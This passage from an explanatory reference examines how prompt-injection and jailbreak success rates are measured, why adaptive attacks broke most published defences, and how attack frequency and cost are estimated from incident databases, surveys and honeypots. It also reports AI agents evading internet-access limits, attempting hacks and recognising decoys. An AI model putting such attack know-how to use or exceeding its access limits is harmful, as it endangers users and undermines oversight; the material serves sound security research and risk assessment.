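The goal matters as much. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its reply also hid this from the user. Dropping the second condition could only have raised the rates. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives an average success rate of 57% for five goals. The average gives equal weight to each goal, though one was to send a harmless email to a stranger and another was to steal and delete the user's files and demand a ransom.

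Somebody also has to judge whether each attack worked, and researchers often leave this to a program. If the program that judges the shoe shop's agent counts every message saying "I have refunded you", it will include cases where the refund software refused to pay. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how such errors distort the result:

measured rate = T·α + F·(1 − α)

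where α is the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example, attacks on two systems both truly succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if T is 76% and F is 16% for one system, while T is 90% and F is 30% for the other.

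Finally, the test cases may not measure what they are supposed to. One study of jailbreaks reported success rates above 80% for requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and found that answering clearly broke the rules in one case, was borderline in seven and was allowed in two.

### From one attempt to a hundred

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

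1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack with a 1% success rate has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. This is the arithmetic behind Willison's objection to filters that catch 99% of attacks.

Real test results don't follow the formula closely. The table compares the formula's predictions with measurements from CAISI, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and from the report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The Opus 5 figures are for the model without additional safeguards.

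| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five goals | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 5, using a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, mainly because p is an average over cases that differ in difficulty. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The attacker tried each of the other 13 scenarios 200 times and never succeeded. In the extreme case, a 1% average could come from an attack that always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the others. Making 100 attempts at every scenario would then still break only 1% of them.

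Attempts can also be near-copies of each other. In the research that Zorz describes, one automated tool found 7,132 successful attacks and another found 4,282. On 40 tasks where the model was known to be weak, the version trained on the 7,132 attacks failed on up to 19, and the version trained on the 4,282 failed on up to 11, probably because both tools kept rewording a few tricks. An attacker who has failed with one wording of a trick is likely to fail with the next one too.

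Outside a test, the attacker may also learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula assumes. The shoe shop may also block an account after its third strange message, which ends the series.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows for some requests being harder to jailbreak than others. In its model, the share of requests that have resisted every attempt shrinks in proportion to N⁻ᵃ, where N is the number of attempts per request and a depends on how many requests are very hard to jailbreak. If 60% of requests have resisted 100 attempts each and a is 0.4, then about 24% (0.6 × 10⁻⁰·⁴) would still resist after 1,000 attempts. Using 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage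 points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

Allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose one attack always works on 20% of requests and never on the rest, while another has a 5% chance per attempt on every request. After one attempt, the first has four times the success rate of the second. After 15 attempts, the first is still at 20% and the second has reached 54%. Feng and colleagues observed such a reversal between two real methods, also at 15 attempts.

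### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of attack success rates is fair only if the rates measure the same thing and do so accurately. They liken comparing rates that measure different things to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new drug and three-year survival for the old one.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an uneven comparison in a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The new method had 392 attempts at each request, while the rival had one. Even a method that works 1% of the time would succeed on 98% of requests if it had 392 independent attempts. In their own experiment, they sent a model unaltered requests 50 times each, with its randomness setting turned up, and succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the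 same model, though with a different judge. Much of the apparent power of a sophisticated jailbreak may therefore come from repetition.

The same model can also get very different scores on different tests, and a company could truthfully advertise any of them. Single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition and 4.7% in the benchmark that The Decoder reported. The competition counted every participant's failed drafts, while the benchmark used attacks described as "very strong".

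Comparisons within one test are safer but can still be unfair. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts, using the same collection of attacks, succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because people had developed some of those attacks against Gemini.

### Testing a defence with an attacker who knows it

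A fixed collection of attacks also goes out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had "saturated" common robustness tests, meaning they did so well that the tests no longer revealed much. OpenAI responded by training a model to find new attacks.

An adaptive test uses attacks designed for the particular defence. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81%. The increase came from the new attacks, as the model had resisted the old ones better than its predecessor did.

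*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in this way. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording to the model's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
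| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Relies on a check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | 100% for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knows its design |

Existing attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure the judge had not counted them by mistake. They caution against ranking the defences by these figures, because the tests differed. On a selection of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively broke every one.

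#### Are such attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and many attempts, which few criminals have. Anthropic calls the attacker in its own tests "deliberately permissive" for similar reasons. A real attacker usually can't practise on the exact system they are targeting, and every failed attempt increases the risk of detection. In the competition, participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

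Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle and also assume an attacker with ample resources. Encryption withstands such an attacker because breaking it would take more computing than anyone has. A defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors does not provide comparable protection.

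CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. Someone who could never have developed such an attack could therefore buy or copy one.

The reply is a convincing criticism of papers that claimed near-zero success rates. It leaves open whether the shoe shop should install a filter, since a filter that a determined attacker can beat may still make a scam unprofitable. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend filters as limited protection against unsophisticated attacks.

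For that decision, the shop needs success rates at several levels of attacker effort. The research that Zorz describes provides them for agents trained with a new method. Ready-made attacks on these agents succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 attempts succeeded at up to 10% of the 40 known weak spots.

### What a failed attack proves

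A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and that the testers' effort was enough to exploit it, but failed attacks prove less. Anthropic made 1,290 attempts to hijack Opus 5 while it used a browser in "auto mode", which adds safeguards that look for injected text and block dangerous actions, and all of them failed. By a common rule of thumb, n independent failures give 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 3/n, which here is 0.23%. But Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. If the ten attempts in each scenario were near-copies, n is only 129 and the limit rises to 2.3%.

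Either limit applies only to attacks like those tested. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Johann Rehberger later tried three versions of a targeted attack on Anthropic's coding agent in auto mode, five times each, and succeeded in 60% to 80% of the runs. Cyber Security News' *Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode Hijacked via Prompt Injection* contrasts this with the 0.00% success rate Anthropic had reported for a fixed set of scenarios. Both results can be correct. Fifteen runs are too few to give a precise rate, but enough to show that the weakness exists.

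An attack success rate doesn't measure how often criminals will attack. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, not as an estimate of "real-world attack frequencies". If attacks on the shoe shop's agent succeed 0.5% of the time, the shop could pay anywhere from no false refunds in a year, if nobody tries, to 5,000, if there are a million attempts.

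## Estimating how often attacks happen and what they cost

To budget for false refunds, the shoe shop needs to know how many people will try to trick its agent. Nobody keeps a complete count of attacks on AI systems. Incident databases, surveys and decoy servers provide partial counts, each with its own bias.

### Incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm, many of them from the news. Apruzzese and colleagues searched one in 2022 and got only a handful of results for attacks on machine learning.

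By March 2026, the AI Incident Database had grown to 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). They covered only 1,366 incidents, about four reports per incident, so a count of reports partly measures press attention. Attacks are a minority of incidents. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from the database and found that unreliable outputs and bias were the most common problems.

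The contents of an incident collection depend on where its compilers look. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 6,639 labelled "incidents" involving language models, of which 6,297 come from catalogues of software vulnerabilities and 342 from a database of AI controversies. The 95% share from vulnerability catalogues results from the compilers' choice of sources and does not measure how much of the trouble with language models concerns security. An entry in a vulnerability catalogue also describes a weakness, which attackers may never have exploited.

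*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 199 incidents with AI agents by type of evidence. Researchers demonstrated 89 of them on products, and 76 of those (85%) were prompt injections. Another 72 incidents caused harm in the wild, but only two of these (3%) were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker. The rest came from companies' own tests and from reports of attack campaigns.

Neither percentage measures how common prompt injection is, because researchers choose which attacks to demonstrate and victims report only what they notice. The most common harm in real attacks was lost data, which an owner is likely to discover, while the theft of a contract may leave no sign.

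The same catalogue lists 13 incidents without an attacker for 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026. Incidents with an attacker increased much less, from 50 to 59. Agents probably caused more trouble in 2026, since more people used them. But AI companies also began searching their old records that summer, which would raise the count even if agents behaved no worse.

### A survey of 139 practitioners

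Surveys can uncover attacks that never reached the news. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 people who work with AI whether they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but their descriptions of what happened support a much lower figure.

| What the 24 respondents described | Number |
|---|---|
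| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another kind of attack, such as the theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Of the five attacks on machine learning, three were evasion and two were poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, though the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In the third, job applicants spammed a recruitment system. In the clearer poisoning case, workers who labelled training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

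Five out of 139 is 3.6%. Even with a random sample of that size, any true share from about 1% to 8% would be plausible. Grosse and colleagues instead recruited through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a toolkit used to test models against attacks, so people interested in the subject were probably overrepresented. Several people declined to take part because they had no experience of the topic, which would also push the share up. The share could also be too low, because one person declined for reasons of confidentiality and respondents could not report attacks they had missed.

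The 3.6% isn't an annual rate either, because the question had no time limit. The survey also predates the spread of language model agents. Still, respondents described attacks on machine learning about a fifth as often as a headline figure of 17.3% would have suggested.

### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy computer that defenders leave open to attack so that they can record what intruders do. Since it has no legitimate users, almost any activity on it is suspicious.

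Reworr and Volkov (2024), from the research organisation Palisade Research, adapted this idea in *LLM Agent Honeypot* to look for AI agents. They placed prompt injections in the login message, in some files and in the responses to common commands. They used these to tell any language model reading them to do something unusual first, such as enter a made-up command. An ordinary attack script can't understand such an instruction, so it would ignore it.

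A human intruder might obey the injection out of curiosity, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. In their own tests, agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, too fast for a person to read the request and type a reply. Most scripts were just as fast, so speed can distinguish agents from people but not from scripts. One visitor obeyed the injection but often took more than ten seconds between commands, which suggested a human.

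The decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts in about three months, of which eight may have come from AI agents. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard showed a total of 16.6 million attempts by December 2025. It listed 14 potential agents, which had passed the injection test, and three "confirmed" agents, which had passed both tests.

The 14 potential agents amount to less than one per million attempts, but the share of attackers who used an agent may be different, because one attacker can make many attempts. One internet address made more than 156,000, probably by running a script. The 14 potential agents came from only seven addresses, so some of them may have been the same attacker returning.

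The test can also miss agents. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection, and an attacking agent that ignores the planted text looks like a script. Some agents also recognise decoys. In one test, an agent identified common honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions included clues and 19% of the time when they didn't. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built decoys that don't rely on injection. In one, an agent must write a short record of a change before it receives a password, and the wording helps reveal which model wrote it. The wording and the names that agents gave for themselves together identified the right model among 15 candidates about 90% of the time. The researchers ran these agents themselves, so the result doesn't add to the count of real attacks.

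Amazon's cloud company, AWS, runs a far larger network, with tens of thousands of decoys. Sugue (2026), in *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target*, reports that these decoys recorded 6.2 million attempts to exploit known flaws in AI systems between July and September 2026, about nine times the 680,000 or so recorded between January and March. Attempts on other technologies grew by only about 80% in that time. AWS found that AI systems were the fastest-growing target, not necessarily the most attacked, so the headline's "top target" overstates the finding.

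These attempts mostly targeted the software around models, such as the servers that run them, and an ordinary script can make such an attempt. They show growing interest in AI systems but not how many attackers use AI. AWS recorded one intruder that it judged to be an autonomous agent. The intruder read the descriptions of some unfamiliar tools, used one to steal decoy passwords within 348 milliseconds, and then carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes without a syntax error. AWS expressed only "moderate confidence" in this judgement because it could see what the intruder did but not what was controlling it.

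### When nobody has reported an attack

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the academic literature on attacks on AI agents is large but documented incidents are few, and it describes the attacks' "currently low prevalence". Whether few documented incidents imply low prevalence depends on how many attacks people would have noticed.

Suppose 300 shops use the same refund agent, and none has reported a successful attack this year. Let p be the chance that any one shop suffers such an attack in a year. If the shops are independent and would notice every attack, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% this is about 5%. A higher rate would make a year without attacks even less likely, so 1% is the 95% upper bound. For n shops, the bound comes from solving

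(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, the same rule of thumb that applies to failed attacks in a test.

If a shop would notice only a fraction d of successful attacks, the chance of a noticed attack falls to p·d, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(n·d)

With d = 10%, the bound for 300 shops rises from 1% to 10%. At that rate, about 30 shops would have lost money and an average of three would notice, but there is a 5% chance that none would. If d were 1%, the bound would be 100%, and we could infer nothing about the rate from the lack of reports.

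The value of d for AI incidents is unknown, but some cases suggest that it can be low. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, but when Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins, neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed anything. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that used a web security service to get around limits on their internet access and tried three times to hack providers of public data. The activity goes back to at least 6 March 2026, but the researchers published their findings on 23 September, so a count of public reports in April would have missed it.

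Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect attacks by AI agents to be especially hard to detect, because the agents can vary their behaviour and blend in with legitimate ones. They conclude that policymakers lack the evidence to assess the threat.

A shop can estimate its own d. If testers obtain 50 false refunds and the shop's accountants spot 20 of them, d is about 40%. If the other 299 shops are equally alert, the bound is 2.5%. The formula still assumes that the shops are independent. If all 300 rely on the same monitoring service and it can't detect a new kind of attack, d is zero for that attack in every shop, and adding more shops doesn't help.

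### Vulnerability scores

Security teams can't fix every flaw at once, so they use scores and lists to decide which to fix first. Three of the best known provide different information.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, so EchoLeak could score 9.3 without any known victims.

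The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. If 50 flaws each have a score of 2%, attackers should exploit, on average, one of them in that time. The score covers attacks anywhere, so it isn't the probability that a particular company will be attacked.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. An entry is good evidence for level 4 on this reference's scale. The absence of an entry is much weaker evidence that a flaw hasn't been exploited, because attacks can go unreported.

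All three work best for a specific mistake in a specific version of a program, which a software update can fix. They suit a flaw in the server that runs a model, but not a model's tendency to follow instructions planted in its input.

| System | Why it fits prompt injection badly |
|---|---|
| CVSS | The same weakness may be harmless in a chatbot and severe in an agent that can make payments, and an attack may work only some of the time |
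| EPSS | It learns from past attacks that security tools could recognise, while an injection can be any sentence in an email |
| CISA's catalogue | It lists only flaws with an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and a clear remedy |

An agent that logs in with a password it found in an old file may not exploit any listed flaw. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing AIVSS, a separate scoring system for agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) cites version 0.8. Such a system could account for an agent's permissions, but a better severity score would still not show how often attacks happen.

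### How one answer can dominate a loss survey

Estimates of what attacks cost often come from surveys. Florêncio and Herley criticised this method in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011) because a few respondents account for most of the reported losses, and researchers extrapolate from their answers to the whole population.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people in a country of 200 million adults how much they lost to online fraud last year. Twenty people report losing $100 each, one reports losing $50,000, and the rest report losing nothing. The average reported loss is $52, so the national estimate is $10.4 billion. The person who reported $50,000 accounts for $10 billion of that. If that person meant $5,000 and typed an extra zero, the estimate should have been $1.4 billion.

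Wrong answers distort an opinion poll much less. One wrong answer among 1,000 changes the result by 0.1 percentage points, and mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. In a loss survey, nobody can report a loss below zero, so no answer can offset an invented loss of $50,000.

Deleting the largest answer is risky because it may be true. If one adult in 10,000 loses $50,000, the national loss from these cases is $1 billion. About nine out of ten surveys of 1,000 people would include no such victim and miss the whole amount, while most of the others would overstate it tenfold. A larger sample helps, as does checking the biggest claims against bank records. Losses reported to the police don't have to be multiplied up from a sample, but they leave out everyone who never reported a loss.

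### An expected loss as a range

A company with poor data can still estimate its expected annual loss if it states a range. The shoe shop's annual loss from false refunds is the number of attempts in a year, times the share that succeed, times the loss per success. The figures below are invented.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that succeed | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
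| Loss per success | $100 | $150 | $200 |
| Annual loss | $100 | $7,500 | $200,000 |

The high estimate is 2,000 times the low one. If the shop gives the low case a 50% chance, the middle case 40% and the high case 10%, the expected loss is

0.5 × $100 + 0.4 × $7,500 + 0.1 × $200,000 = $23,050

Most of the expected loss comes from the least likely case. Suppose that making the refund software wait for a warehouse scan costs $10,000 a year and stops nearly all false refunds. The scan costs more than it would save in the middle case, but less than it would save on average across all the cases. If the high case has only a 2% chance and the low case 58%, the expected loss falls to about $7,060, which is less than the cost of the scan.

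The shop should therefore find out how plausible the high case is. The number of attempts is the most uncertain figure. Its range is hundredfold, compared with tenfold for the success rate and twofold for the loss. A few months of logs would narrow that range more cheaply than another round of red teaming, though attempts that look like honest complaints won't be identifiable in them. Attempts may also increase once a trick becomes known, because their number depends on whether attackers expect to profit.

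### A model of cyber risk from AI misuse

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a similar calculation for nine kinds of attack on other people's systems, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The project, led by the non-profit SaferAI, estimates annual economic damage as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

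For each kind of attack, the researchers first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents and an expert's review. They then estimated how AI would change each factor. They calculated the chance of success by dividing an attack into steps that must all succeed. In an invented example with five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the attack works 33% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 90%, the attack works 59% of the time.

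#### Where the estimates came from

No data existed on how much AI changes most of these factors, so Murray and colleagues asked experts. They invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who agreed considered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies.

The experts estimated real-world effects from test results, such as how many criminals would attempt an attack with the help of an AI system that can solve a certain hacking exercise. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and gave a second set of estimates. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets experts learn from each other without having to agree.

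The full set of scenarios needed thousands of estimates, so for the other eight the researchers instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values and repeated the process many times. This produced a spread of possible losses instead of a single number.

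#### How uncertain the results were

In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. It was lower for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these two decreases partly to the simulated experts' judgment that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower than those in the original estimates without AI. The narrower ranges excluded some of the rare, very large losses, which lowered the average.

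Both human and simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario for small companies, so their estimates can be compared directly. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

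Multiplying the four factors together helps explain such a large gap. If two experts differ by a factor of 1.8 on each one, always in the same direction, their totals differ by a factor of 10.5. Nobody knows the true values, so neither set of answers is a reliable standard for judging the other. One human expert gave an estimate that was a third of the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

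The human experts' average loss was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes because, as with the shoe shop's refunds, rare but very large losses accounted for most of the average.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They hope that publishing the numbers will show experts where they disagree. The model is already useful for this, because someone who thinks AI will triple ransomware losses has to say whether it will bring more attackers, more attempts, more successes or larger ransoms, and others can then look for evidence on that factor. The estimates treat the AI of October 2025 as the state of the art, and the NCSC now considers any risk analysis from that year likely to be out of date.
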